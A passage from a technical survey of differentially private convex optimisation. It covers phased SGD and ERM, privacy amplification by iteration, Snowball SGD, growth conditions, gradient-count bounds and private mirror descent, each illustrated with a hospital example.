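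The algorithm that Bassily and colleagues published in 2019 has a smaller bound, 0.011, but it uses 5.6 million gradients, while phased SGD uses 100,000, one per patient. Both need a smooth loss. With the best step size, phased SGD allows a smoothness constant $\beta$ of up to about 2,700 in the running example.

The proof uses only the average squared length of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian. *Faster Rates of Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Su, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a version with Laplace noise that satisfies pure privacy and has the optimal rate $LD(1/\sqrt n + d/(\varepsilon n))$ for smooth losses. With the pure-privacy noise from output perturbation, the sum above gives 0.16 for the hospital, which is again a weak guarantee despite the optimal rate.

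### Phased ERM for losses with kinks

The sensitivity bound for phased SGD fails for losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss. Feldman and colleagues therefore gave a second algorithm, phased ERM, which replaces the gradient steps in phase $i$ with the minimisation of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} f(w, z_j) + \frac{1}{\eta_i n_i}\|w - w_{i-1}\|^2$$

over the records of that phase. The penalty makes this objective strongly convex with parameter $2/(\eta_i n_i)$, so replacing one record moves the minimiser by at most $L\eta_i$, whether or not the loss is smooth. This is output perturbation, repeated with a penalty that grows eightfold in each phase and always pulls towards the latest estimate.

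The solver only needs to get within $L^2\eta_i/n_i$ of the minimum value. Strong convexity then puts its answer within $L\eta_i$ of the minimiser, so the sensitivity at most triples. The solver is random and reaches this accuracy only with probability $1 - \delta$, so the guarantee is approximate privacy. The records now determine the whole objective, so the population bound needs uniform stability again. This adds a term of order $L^2\eta_i$, the same order as a term already in the bound for phased SGD. The rest of the telescoping proof is unchanged. The method achieves the optimal rate for every convex Lipschitz loss and uses about $n^2$ gradients.

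The method is still in use. Lowy localises recursively to handle heavy-tailed data under pure privacy, and *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) reduces the user-level problem, where each person contributes many records, to a series of regularised ERM problems.

### Privacy from later steps

The same 2020 paper also reaches the optimal rate without phases. This second method uses the idea, from *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018), that if an algorithm keeps its intermediate points secret, the noise in later steps also protects records used in earlier steps.

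Consider one pass of noisy gradient descent that uses one record per step, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of each gradient, and releases only the last point. Two runs on datasets that differ in record $t$ are identical until step $t$, which moves them at most $2L\eta$ apart. Ordinary composition relies on the noise of step $t$ alone to hide this gap, at a cost of $\rho = 2L^2/\sigma^2$. The new argument divides the gap among the $m = n - t + 1$ steps from $t$ to the end. Each step has to hide only $2L\eta/m$, which costs $2L^2/(m^2\sigma^2)$, and the $m$ costs add up to

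$$\rho = \frac{2L^2}{\sigma^2(n - t + 1)}.$$

After the first noisy step, the two runs have overlapping distributions, no longer separated by a fixed distance. The proof therefore uses a shifted divergence, the smallest divergence between the distributions after moving each outcome of one of them by at most some distance $z$. Adding noise reduces the necessary shift by any chosen amount $a$, but adds a term to the bound equal to the divergence between the noise and a copy of it shifted by $a$. A gradient step on a smooth convex loss never increases distances, so it doesn't increase the shift. By the last step the shift is zero, and the sum of the added terms bounds the ordinary divergence. The bound is exact when the gradient steps do nothing, since the noise draws then add up to one Gaussian with $m$ times the variance.

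The first record's privacy loss is thus $1/n$ of the last record's. Unlike amplification by subsampling, this argument works even if the order of the records is fixed and public. It therefore suits training across many devices, where an observer may see who takes part in each step. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) extended the argument to random gradient steps, and so to algorithms that draw their batches at random.

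The last records are the hardest to protect, because little noise is added after them. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues suggested using public records for the final steps. With $m$ public records, the error from privacy noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt m$, and about $d$ of them, up to logarithms, make it comparable to the sampling error. Without public records, their one-pass method has an error of order $\sqrt{d/(\varepsilon^2n)}$, which is 0.1 for the hospital, ignoring logarithms.

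### Snowball SGD

Feldman and colleagues removed the need for public data by making the batches larger towards the end. In a batch of $B$ records, replacing one moves the average gradient by at most $2L/B$, so a larger batch compensates for the missing later noise. With $T$ steps and noise vectors about as long as the gradient bound $L$, the batch at step $t$ needs

$$B_t = \left\lceil\frac{2}{s}\sqrt{\frac{d}{T - t + 1}}\right\rceil$$

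records for everyone to have the same guarantee $\rho = s^2/2$. They call this method Snowball SGD. For the hospital, the first batch has three patients and the last has 338, and there are about 15,500 steps. In general, $T$ steps need at most $T + 4\sqrt{dT}/s$ records. An error of order $LD/\sqrt T$ is therefore also of order $LD(1/\sqrt n + \sqrt d/(sn))$, the optimal rate.

The privacy argument covers only the last point, while the usual convergence theorems cover the average of all the points, which can reveal information that the last point does not. Suppose a process starts at a secret number $X_0$, either 0 or 1. For the first 100 of 10,000 steps it only adds noise with standard deviation 0.01. At every later step it resets to zero and adds fresh noise. The last point carries no information about $X_0$. The average contains $X_0/100$ plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0006,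 so the two possible values of $X_0$ are about 17 standard deviations apart and anyone who sees the average can tell which value it was. Feldman and colleagues also constructed convex losses for which gradient descent behaves this way.

Snowball SGD therefore depends on separate convergence results for the last point. With a fixed step size, the known bound has an extra factor of $\ln T$. Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli removed the logarithm in 2019 by halving the step size each time the number of remaining steps halves. That schedule needs larger batches and has a larger constant, which together outweigh the benefit of removing the logarithm at the hospital's size. Snowball SGD's proven error is about 0.26 with the fixed step size and about 0.5 with the logarithm-free schedule, so phased SGD has a much better guarantee.

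### Strongly convex losses

If the population loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex, a small excess risk forces the weights to be close to the minimiser, and a closer start makes the next run more accurate. Feldman and colleagues turned this into a general reduction. Suppose a private algorithm for convex losses starts at distance $\Delta$ from the minimiser and has error at most

$$cL\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt d}{sn}\right).$$

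The phased method runs it about $\log_2\log_2 n$ times, each time starting from the previous output and using twice as many fresh records. The hospital would need five runs, the first on about 3,000 patients and the last on about 48,000.

Let $e_i$ be the expected excess risk after run $i$. By strong convexity, the average squared distance to the minimiser is at most $2e_i/\lambda$. Substituting this into the error bound for the next run gives

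$$e_{i+1} \le \sqrt{e_i E_i}, \qquad E_i = \frac{2c^2L^2}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} + \frac{\sqrt d}{sn_i}\right)^2,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of records in the run. The new error is at most the geometric mean of the old error and the target $E_i$, so each run halves the logarithm of the ratio between them. That ratio is at most about $n$ at the start, and $\log_2\log_2 n$ halvings reduce it to a constant. The final excess population risk is of order

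$$\frac{L^2}{\lambda}\left(\frac1n + \frac{d}{s^2n^2}\right),$$

which is optimal when $\lambda$ is of order $L/D$. The best earlier bound, from 2014, was of order $L^2\sqrt d/(\lambda\varepsilon n)$ up to logarithms. Strong convexity squares both terms of the convex rate, so the dimension at which privacy starts to dominate is still about 7,200 for the hospital.

The constant $c$ is squared too, so with $c = 10$ the paper's final bound has a factor of 800. For the hospital with $\lambda = 1$, the guarantee is about 0.01, while the rate without constants is 0.00001. Strong convexity therefore reduces the proven guarantee only from 0.028 to 0.01, although it reduces the rate without constants almost four-hundredfold.

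With phased SGD as the inner algorithm, the reduction works for $\beta/\lambda$ up to order $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. A direct version of phased SGD for strongly convex losses allows a ratio of order $n/\log n$, but its error has extra logarithms. Phased ERM does not require smoothness.

Su and colleagues showed that even the sampling term $1/n$ can shrink if the smallest achievable loss, $F(w^*)$, is close to zero. For smooth, strongly convex, non-negative losses, their bound replaces $1/n$ with a multiple of $F(w^*)/n$ plus a term of order $1/n^\tau$, where $\tau$ is any constant above 1 for which $n \ge (\beta/\lambda)^\tau$. The hidden constants grow at least as fast as $2^{2\tau^2}$, and Su and colleagues report that these constants make the algorithm perform poorly in practice.

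### Growth between convex and strongly convex

Many losses rise away from their minimum faster than an arbitrary convex function has to, without being strongly convex. The Tsybakov noise condition measures this with an exponent $\theta > 1$ and a constant $\lambda > 0$:

$$F(w) - F(w^*) \ge \lambda\|w - w^*\|^\theta \quad \text{for all } w \in W,$$

where $w^*$ is the minimiser closest to $w$. It restricts only the population loss, so the losses of single records can be flat in many directions. Strong convexity implies $\theta = 2$. A smaller exponent means a sharper minimum, and a very large one says almost nothing.

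Localisation leads to the rate in two steps. Let $r = 1/\sqrt n + \sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$. Inside a region of radius $R$, a private algorithm can reach an error of order $LRr$. By the growth condition, every point with that error lies within $(LRr/\lambda)^{1/\theta}$ of a minimiser, so the region can shrink to that radius. It stops shrinking at $R = (Lr/\lambda)^{1/(\theta-1)}$, where the error is

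$$LRr = \left(\frac{L^\theta}{\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{\theta-1}} r^{\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}}.$$

The running example with $\lambda = 1$ shows how the rate interpolates:

| Growth exponent $\theta$ | Power of $r$ | Rate, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.00000008 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.0007 |
| no growth condition | 1 | 0.0043 |

The constant $\lambda$ matters as much as the exponent $\theta$. The linear loss on a ball, which gave the lower bounds for ERM, has $\theta = 2$ and $\lambda$ equal to half the length of the data mean. In the hard datasets that length is of order $r$, so $L^2r^2/\lambda$ is also of order $r$, which is no better than the rate for general convex losses.

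Su and colleagues list problems with growth exponent $\theta = 2$ that need not be strongly convex. One is linear regression with squared loss, if the weights lie in a bounded polyhedron and the data are bounded. Another is any smooth, convex, Lipschitz problem on a ball, if the unconstrained minimum is strictly lower than the minimum on the ball. The ball's curved surface then makes the loss grow at least quadratically away from the constrained minimiser. Regression with the loss $|y - \langle w, x\rangle|^\theta$ for an integer $\theta > 2$ has growth exponent $\theta$ when the weights are constrained by a bound on the sum or the maximum of their absolute values.

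### When nobody knows the exponent

The growth exponent depends on the unknown population, so an algorithm that needs it as an input is hard to use. Asi, Levy and Duchi (2021), in *Adapting to Function Difficulty and Growth Conditions in Private Optimization*, first showed that an algorithm can adapt to it in principle. They analysed the inverse sensitivity mechanism, which draws each possible answer with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of records that must change for that answer to be the exact minimiser. Under pure privacy, its excess empirical risk is of order $(d/(\varepsilon n))^{\theta/(\theta-1)}$ up to logarithms, although the mechanism never uses $\theta$. But sampling from the mechanism is computationally intractable in general.

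Their practical algorithm needs only a lower bound $\bar\theta > 1$ on the exponent. It splits the records into about $2\log n/(\bar\theta - 1)$ equal parts. On each part it runs a localisation algorithm inside a ball around the current estimate, then halves the radius. While the ball contains the minimiser, the error falls in proportion to the radius. At some unknown stage the ball may become too small to contain the minimiser. After that, each run can increase the loss only by an amount proportional to its radius. Because the radii halve, all the later runs together add at most a constant multiple of the error at that stage, so the algorithm does not need to detect that stage.

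The argument requires the minimiser to stay inside the ball at every stage up to the turning point, so it needs error bounds that hold with high probability, not just in expectation. Asi and colleagues proved such bounds, including one for general convex losses under pure privacy. Ganesh, Thakurta and Upadhyay later removed the extra logarithmic factors from that bound.

In concurrent work, Su and colleagues pointed out a practical problem with the shrinking balls. Every gradient step must project onto the intersection of $W$ with a ball, and standard methods compute that projection only approximately, which can break the sensitivity bound. They instead repeat phased SGD on $W$ itself, doubling the number of records each run, as in the reduction for strongly convex losses. Each run divides the logarithm of the ratio between the current error and the target by $\theta$ instead of 2, so about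 $\log_{\bar\theta}\log_2 n$ runs are enough. The method also removes the extra logarithmic factors. The number of runs increases as $\bar\theta$ approaches 1, and with 100,000 records the theorem requires $\bar\theta$ to be at least about 1.2.

For constant $\theta \ge 2$, both papers prove lower bounds that match the privacy term, up to logarithmic factors, under pure and approximate privacy. For $\theta$ between 1 and 2, Asi and colleagues prove a matching bound only for a single weight under pure privacy. They left open the case $\theta = 1$, where the loss rises linearly from its minimum, as it does for the hinge loss with a penalty on absolute weights. Non-private optimisation algorithms converge exponentially fast in this case, and they asked whether the excess loss due to privacy could also become exponentially small.

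### Growth without a useful Lipschitz constant

All of these rates contain the Lipschitz constant $L$, which a few extreme records can make very large. *Beyond Ordinary Lipschitz Constraints* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces $L$ with a bound on the moments of the gradient length. In its example of regression with a fourth-power loss and Gaussian features cut off at $\pm n$, the Lipschitz constant grows like a power of $n$, while the moments stay constant.

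Their algorithm runs localisation with clipped gradients and sets the noise by the clipping threshold instead of $L$. If the $2k$-th moment is bounded, the error is of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \left(\frac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{\frac{k-1}{k}}\right)^{\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}}$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the moment and on $\lambda$. The loss must still have some finite Lipschitz constant, but its size does not enter the bound. For large $k$ the rate approaches the one for bounded gradients. For $k = 2$ the privacy term inside the bracket is 0.034 for the hospital instead of 0.0012.

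A further theorem drops the Lipschitz condition and needs only a bound on the $k$-th moment. It applies only when $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of records $n$ grows, and Xu and colleagues give the condition in their summary of results as $\varepsilon$ of order $1/n$, up to logarithms. At that level the hospital's privacy term is larger than 1 and the guarantee would be trivial, so this method leaves the problem of unbounded gradients largely unsolved.

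They also compared localisation with tuned DP-SGD on three public datasets with 123 to 300 features. On fourth-power regression, the localised method matched or beat DP-SGD in most cases. On regularised logistic regression, where the gradients are well behaved, DP-SGD was better on two of the three datasets.

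## How many gradient evaluations the optimal rate needs

Phased SGD reaches the optimal SCO rate with one gradient per patient, or 100,000 for the hospital, but only for smooth losses. Phased ERM also covers losses with kinks, but it needs about $n^2$ gradients, or ten billion. Without privacy, one pass of stochastic gradient descent is optimal for both kinds of loss. In 2020 Bassily and colleagues called it an interesting open problem to prove that private algorithms need quadratic time for non-smooth losses. Within a year two groups had found faster algorithms, and the minimum number of gradients is still unknown. The counts below drop constants and logarithms and take $\varepsilon = 1$.

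### What a kink does to a single pass

One pass over the data takes $n$ steps of size about $D/(L\sqrt n)$. If the loss is smooth, replacing one record moves the final point by at most $2D/\sqrt n$, which is 0.006 for the hospital, and a little noise hides that. If the loss is not smooth, steps on the records that both datasets share can also move the two runs apart, adding up to $2\eta L\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps of size $\eta$. For a single pass this is $2D$, which exceeds the diameter $D$ of the feasible set, so the stability bound is useless.

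Bassily and colleagues showed that this drift can happen, using a loss that is the maximum of many linear functions plus a slight slope controlled by one record. The slope pushes one run onto a path where every gradient is at right angles to the current position, so $T$ steps move it a distance of order $\eta L\sqrt T$. For a single pass, the construction needs about as many weights as records, so it does not show whether the drift can happen in the hospital's case of 1,000 weights.

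Smoothing the loss first solves this problem for a support vector machine. Feldman and colleagues' guarantee for phased SGD holds for a smoothness constant $\beta$ of order $L\sqrt n/D$, which is about 316 for the hospital. A Huberised hinge loss with that $\beta$ differs from the true hinge loss by at most 0.0004, far below the sampling term of 0.0032, so one pass over the data with the smoothed loss is enough.

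The hinge loss is easy to smooth because its smoothed version has a simple formula. For a general loss, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\rho$ to each weight before computing the gradient takes less computation than using the Moreau envelope. The average result is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which has smoothness constant $L/\rho$ and differs from the original by at most $L\rho\sqrt d$. Reducing this bound to $LD/\sqrt n$ requires $\rho = D/\sqrt{nd}$, or 0.0001 for the hospital. The smoothness constant is then 10,000, which is $\sqrt d$ times too large for phased SGD.

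### Fewer rounds, larger batches

Suppose a noisy gradient method runs for $T$ rounds and samples $b$ records in each. Because amplification by sampling is weak when a step has little noise, the noise must be at least of order $L/b$ in each coordinate. After averaging over $T$ rounds, it adds an error of order $LD\sqrt d/(b\sqrt T)$. This matches the optimal privacy term $LD\sqrt d/n$ if $b = n/\sqrt T$, and the total number of gradients is then

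$$bT = n\sqrt T.$$

With one record per round, the method takes $T = n^2$ rounds and so computes $n^2$ gradients. Computing fewer gradients therefore requires an optimiser that takes fewer rounds.

On a Lipschitz loss, ordinary gradient steps take $1/\alpha^2$ rounds to reach an error of $\alpha LD$. Reaching the sampling error, where $\alpha = 1/\sqrt n$, therefore takes $n$ rounds of $\sqrt n$ gradients each, or $n^{3/2}$ gradients in total. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2021) proved this count in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization: Optimal Rates in ℓ1 Geometry*. The hospital would need 100,000 rounds of 316 records, or 32 million gradients. With more weights than records, the optimal error is larger, so the count falls to $n^2/\sqrt d$.

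Phased ERM is slow because each phase minimises its objective almost exactly. A later variant keeps the phases but uses a private noisy method in each one instead. The penalised objective is strongly convex, so any point with a small enough excess loss is close to the minimiser, and the next phase only requires a point that close.

Concurrent and independent work by Kulkarni, Lee and Liu (2021), *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps*, reduced the number of rounds by blurring the loss over a small ball. Accelerated gradient descent, which gives the steps momentum, needs only about $\sqrt{\beta D/(\alpha L)}$ rounds on a smooth loss. The blurred loss has $\beta$ of order $L\sqrt d/(\alpha D)$, so the number of rounds is about $d^{1/4}/\alpha$, or about 1,800 for the hospital. The formula $n\sqrt T$ then gives $n^{5/4}d^{1/8}$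 gradients, about 4.2 million.

ERM needs more gradient evaluations than stochastic convex optimisation because its optimal error is smaller. The algorithm of Kulkarni and colleagues uses $n^{3/2}/d^{1/8} + n^2/d$, about 23 million for the hospital. The term $n^2/d$ is $1/\alpha^2$ at the optimal ERM error $\alpha$, which is the number of single-record gradients that stochastic gradient descent would use to reach that error without privacy.

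### Reweighted gradients in small balls

Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2023), in *ReSQueing Parallel and Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found a way to make a blurred loss behave as if it were much smoother. To estimate its gradient at a point $w$ near a reference point $\bar w$, they draw a Gaussian vector $\xi$, compute the gradient of the original loss at $\bar w + \xi$, and multiply it by

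$$\frac{\gamma_\rho(w - \bar w - \xi)}{\gamma_\rho(\xi)},$$

where $\gamma_\rho$ is the Gaussian density with standard deviation $\rho$. Averaged over $\xi$, this is exactly the gradient of the blurred loss at $w$. If $w$ is much closer to $\bar w$ than $\rho$, the ratio is usually close to 1.

With this estimator, two runs that share the record and the vector $\xi$ compute the gradient at the same point, $\bar w + \xi$, even when their current weights differ. A kink between their weights can therefore no longer send them in opposite directions. Their estimates differ only in the ratios, which are similar when the runs are close, so phased SGD works inside the ball almost as it does for a smooth loss.

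Each ball has a tiny radius $r$ of about $\rho$. Moving from ball to ball in the obvious way would take $D/r$ balls, or 10,000 for the hospital. Ball acceleration needs only $K = (D/r)^{2/3}$, about 464. In each ball, the algorithm can use the full privacy budget on a random sample of at most $n/\sqrt K$ records, because sampling divides the privacy loss by $\sqrt K$ and composition over $K$ balls multiplies it by $\sqrt K$. The total is at most $n\sqrt K$ gradients. When $d$ is below $n$, each ball needs only $\sqrt{nd/K}$ gradients, which is also about 464 for the hospital, and the whole algorithm uses about $n + (nd)^{2/3}$.

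| Algorithm | Rounds | Gradients when $d \le n$ | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent, one record per step | $n^2$ | $n^2$ | 10 billion |
| Asi, Feldman and colleagues | $n$ | $n^{3/2}$ | 32 million |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | $d^{1/4}\sqrt n$ | $n^{5/4}d^{1/8}$ | 4.2 million |
| Carmon and colleagues | $(nd)^{1/3}$ balls, many steps in each | $n + (nd)^{2/3}$ | 0.32 million |
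| Phased SGD, smooth losses only | $n$ | $n$ | 0.1 million |

The method of Carmon and colleagues needs only about $n$ gradient evaluations once $n$ exceeds $d^2/\varepsilon^3$. With $d = 1{,}000$ measurements per patient and $\varepsilon = 1$, that threshold is a million patients, whereas privacy stops dominating the error at about a thousand patients, ignoring logarithms.

However, the privacy term in their error bound has an extra factor of $\ln n \cdot \ln^{3/2}(n/\delta)$, which is about 1,470 for the hospital. This factor raises the term from 0.0012 to 1.7, a worse bound than the hospital would get by choosing weights without any data. The result matters for the theory, but it gives the hospital no useful guarantee.

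Carmon and colleagues also explain why their approach does not improve on this count. The number of balls is essentially the best possible for ball acceleration, and each ball already uses about as few gradients as private ERM allows. Further progress with this approach would need a way other than sampling to limit the combined privacy loss of the balls. For data in which each person holds many records, *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) also used blurring for non-smooth losses, and *Nearly Linear-Time User-Level DP-SCO with Optimal Rates* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation to nearly linear time.

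### When rounds cost more than gradients

If the records are on patients' phones, a server has to contact a new set of phones in every round and wait for them. Computing a thousand gradients in parallel then takes little longer than computing one, so the number of rounds matters most. The reweighted gradients also reduce the number of rounds, because the points $\bar w + \xi$ do not depend on the current weights and all the gradients for a ball can be computed at once. Without privacy, reaching an error of 0.0032 with 1,000 weights takes about 464 rounds with reweighted gradients, compared with 100,000 for stochastic gradient descent, and both methods use about the same number of gradients in total.

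For smooth private problems, phased SGD needs about $n$ rounds, one for each gradient step. Accelerated gradient descent on a loss with $\beta$ of order $L/D$ needs only $n^{1/4}$ rounds, or 18 for the hospital. By the formula $n\sqrt T$, sampled batches would need $n^{9/8}$ gradients, about 420,000, and one algorithm from 2024 uses exactly these numbers of rounds and gradients. The algorithm in *Optimal Rates for O(1)-Smooth DP-SCO* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and Thakurta, 2024) avoids the extra gradients by passing over the data once, without sampling, and computing two gradients per record.

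In round $t$, it takes a fresh batch and computes the average gradient $g_t$ at the current point and the average gradient $g_t'$ at the previous point. It then forms the difference

$$t\,g_t - (t-1)\,g_t' = g_t + (t-1)(g_t - g_t').$$

On average, the differences up to round $t$ add up to $t$ times the population gradient at the current point, so every earlier batch helps to estimate the current gradient. One record has little influence on the right-hand side. Changing it changes $g_t$ by order $L/b$. If the loss is smooth and the points move only about $1/t$ per round, the other term changes by a similar amount, despite its factor of $t-1$.

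The algorithm adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds. Any running total is the sum of at most about $\log_2 T$ blocks, and each record affects only about that many, so the noise grows logarithmically with $T$. The error is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

To prove that the points slow down like $1/t$, Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to assume that the population minimiser over all weights lies inside $W$, so that the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Then $n^{1/4}$ rounds are enough, and the hospital would need about 18 rounds of 5,600 patients. Without that assumption they take shorter steps and need $\sqrt n$ rounds of $\sqrt n$ records, or 316 rounds of 316 patients. They suspect that the assumption is unnecessary, since a run with persistently large gradients should soon get stuck at the boundary of $W$.

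The privacy guarantee does not require a convex loss, because every gradient estimate the algorithm uses is already private. It defines neighbouring datasets slightly differently, setting one record's gradient to zero instead of replacing the record. The required smoothness rules out smoothed kinks such as the Huberised hinge loss above, which has $\beta = 316$, whereas the logistic loss has $\beta = 1/4$. Choquette-Choo and colleagues knew of no single-pass algorithm with the optimal rate for general non-smooth losses.

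### Lower bounds on running time

For smooth losses, one pass is close to the best possible. Menart and Nikolov (2025), in *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, proved that any private ERM algorithm with error $\alpha LD$ needs at least order

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}} + \min\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha^2},\, n\right\}$$

gradients, if $\delta$ is at most $1/(16nd)$. The second term applies even without privacy, and at the optimal ERM error it equals $n$ for the hospital.

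Phased SGD can also be adapted to reach a chosen error $\alpha$ with about $\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ gradients. For an error of 0.05 this is roughly 2,800, compared with 400 without privacy. Stronger privacy makes some errors unattainable, but because neither bound contains $\varepsilon$, it does not increase the number of gradients needed for the attainable ones.

Their result for non-smooth losses covers a narrower class of algorithms. In each round, the optimiser sends a batch of query points to an intermediary, called a private oracle, which computes the true gradients and returns one message. The optimiser has no other access to the gradients. The message can be anything, such as a noisy average, a compressed summary or a new set of weights, as long as it satisfies zCDP with parameter $\rho$ with respect to that batch of gradients. DP-SGD fits this model, but phased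 SGD and the method of Carmon and colleagues do not, because they take many steps with raw gradients and add noise only to the result.

If $d$ is at least of order $1/\alpha^2$, every such algorithm needs at least order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2\sqrt\rho},\; \frac{d}{\ln(1/\alpha)}\right\}$$

gradients. Without privacy, $1/\alpha^2$ are enough.

The hard loss contains about $1/\alpha^2$ hidden random directions, and the optimiser must learn all of them to reach a small error. Describing each direction takes information of order $d$. If $s$ gradients in a batch reveal the same direction, group privacy limits the information about it in the message to $s^2\rho$. Learning one direction therefore takes at least about $\sqrt{d/\rho}$ gradients, and multiplying by the number of directions gives the bound. The term $d/\ln(1/\alpha)$ appears because the loss also penalises movement in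 a random half of the space. The proof holds only while most of that half is unknown to the optimiser, and this condition fails after about $d$ distinct queries.

The same argument shows that small batches increase the total number of gradients needed. A batch of $m$ gradients reveals at most $m^2\rho$ about a direction, or $m\rho$ per gradient. With batches of at most $m$, the $\sqrt d/\sqrt\rho$ in the bound therefore becomes $d/(m\rho)$ whenever that is larger. Without privacy, large batches never reduce the total number of gradients.

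At the optimal privacy error, $\alpha = \sqrt d/n$, and with $\rho = 1$, the theorem starts to apply at about $d = n$. The bound grows in proportion to $d$ until $d = n^{4/3}$, which is 4.6 million weights for 100,000 patients. At that point it requires 4.6 million gradients, or 46 per patient, while a non-private algorithm needs about 2,200 for the same error. For larger $d$ the bound is $n^2/\sqrt d$, which Asi, Feldman and colleagues achieve with a method that the theorem covers. No private oracle can therefore improve on this count in this range, however its messages are designed.

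The best known upper and lower bounds still differ when the model has between $n$ and $n^{4/3}$ weights. At $d = n = 100{,}000$, the best private-oracle method uses about 7.5 million gradients, while the lower bound is about 100,000, ignoring its logarithmic factor. Algorithms that keep their intermediate gradients secret use about 4.6 million at that size. Menart and Nikolov still listed the 2021 and 2023 algorithms as the fastest known for non-smooth losses, and the 2026 conference version has the same lower bound for private oracles. The hospital's model has 1,000 weights, far below the range where the lower bound applies, so nothing yet rules out an algorithm that handles every convex Lipschitz loss with one gradient per patient.

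## Distances other than Euclidean: mirror descent and matched noise

Every bound so far measures the gradients and the feasible set by Euclidean length. For some problems this increases the error by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 published risk scores and wants the best weighted average of them. The weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so they lie in the probability simplex. Each patient has a vector $x$ of scores between $-1$ and 1 and an outcome $y = \pm1$, and the loss is $|y - \langle w, x\rangle|$, with gradient $x$ or $-x$.

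No entry of this gradient exceeds 1, but its Euclidean length can be $\sqrt{1000}$, about 32. The simplex has Euclidean diameter $\sqrt 2$, so $LD$ is about 45 and the optimal Euclidean rate gives an error of 0.19. Yet the losses of two weighted averages differ by at most 2 on any patient. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) uses minimisation over the simplex to illustrate this pitfall of Euclidean distance.

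### Norms and their duals

The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector is $\|w\|_p = (\sum_j |w_j|^p)^{1/p}$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute entries, $\ell_2$ is Euclidean length, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. Each norm has a dual,

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|w\| \le 1} \langle g, w\rangle,$$

and the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The inner product $\langle g, w - w'\rangle$ is at most $\|g\|_*\|w - w'\|$, so if $D$ is the diameter of the feasible set in some norm, $L$ must bound the gradients in the dual norm. In the $\ell_1$ norm the simplex has $D = 2$, and $L$ is the largest gradient entry, which is 1.

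Converting an $\ell_p$ problem to Euclidean terms multiplies $LD$ by up to $d^{|1/p - 1/2|}$. The increase comes from the gradients when $p < 2$ and from the feasible set when $p > 2$. For example, a cube with side 1 has $\ell_\infty$ diameter 1 and Euclidean diameter $\sqrt d$. For the hospital, the factor is $\sqrt d$, or 32, at $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, and about 3.2 at $p = 1.5$.

### Mirror descent

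A gradient step minimises the linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty on the squared Euclidean distance from the current point. Mirror descent replaces that penalty by a distance that suits the feasible set. It starts from a convex function $h$ and its Bregman divergence, the gap between $h$ and its tangent,

$$D_h(w, v) = h(w) - h(v) - \langle \nabla h(v), w - v\rangle,$$

and repeats the update

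$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w \in W}\Big\{\langle g_t, w\rangle + \tfrac1\eta D_h(w, w_t)\Big\}.$$

With $h(w) = \frac12\|w\|_2^2$, mirror descent is projected gradient descent. On the simplex, the usual choice is the negative entropy $h(w) = \sum_j w_j\ln w_j$. The update then multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta g_{t,j}}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

The error analysis uses only one property of $h$, strong convexity with parameter 1 in the chosen norm. The update rule implies

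$$\eta\langle g_t, w_t - w^*\rangle \le D_h(w^*, w_t) - D_h(w^*, w_{t+1}) + \eta\langle g_t, w_t - w_{t+1}\rangle - D_h(w_{t+1}, w_t).$$

Let $s$ be the distance from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. Strong convexity makes the last two terms at most $\eta\|g_t\|_*s - s^2/2$, which never exceeds $\eta^2\|g_t\|_*^2/2$. Summing over $T$ steps cancels the intermediate divergences, and the average excess loss is at most

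$$\frac{D_h(w^*, w_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{2}\max_t\|g_t\|_*^2.$$

Negative entropy is strongly convex in the $\ell_1$ norm, and the divergence from equal starting weights to any point of the simplex is at most $\ln d$. As *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise* (2026) points out, the gradient bound does not depend on the dimension in this setting, whereas Euclidean gradient norms grow like $\sqrt d$. Without privacy, the best possible error for $n$ records is of order $\sqrt{\ln d/n}$.

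### Adding noise to mirror descent

Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang (2014) used a private mirror descent for ERM in *Private Empirical Risk Minimization Beyond the Worst Case*. The later version by Asi, Feldman and colleagues averages the gradients of a random batch, adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate and takes a mirror step.

The benefit comes from how mirror descent measures noise. On the simplex, the average gradient has Euclidean sensitivity $2\sqrt d/n$, so a single release with $\rho = 0.0175$ needs noise with standard deviation 0.0034 in each coordinate. The whole noise vector has Euclidean length 0.11, but its largest entry is only about 0.012, and the mirror descent bound depends only on the largest entry. For many full-gradient steps under zCDP, the noise term in the bound becomes

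$$\frac{4L\ln d}{n}\sqrt{\frac d\rho},$$

which is 0.066 for the hospital, compared with 0.15 for noisy gradient descent in Euclidean terms. One factor $\sqrt{\ln d}$ comes from the starting divergence and another from the largest noise entry.
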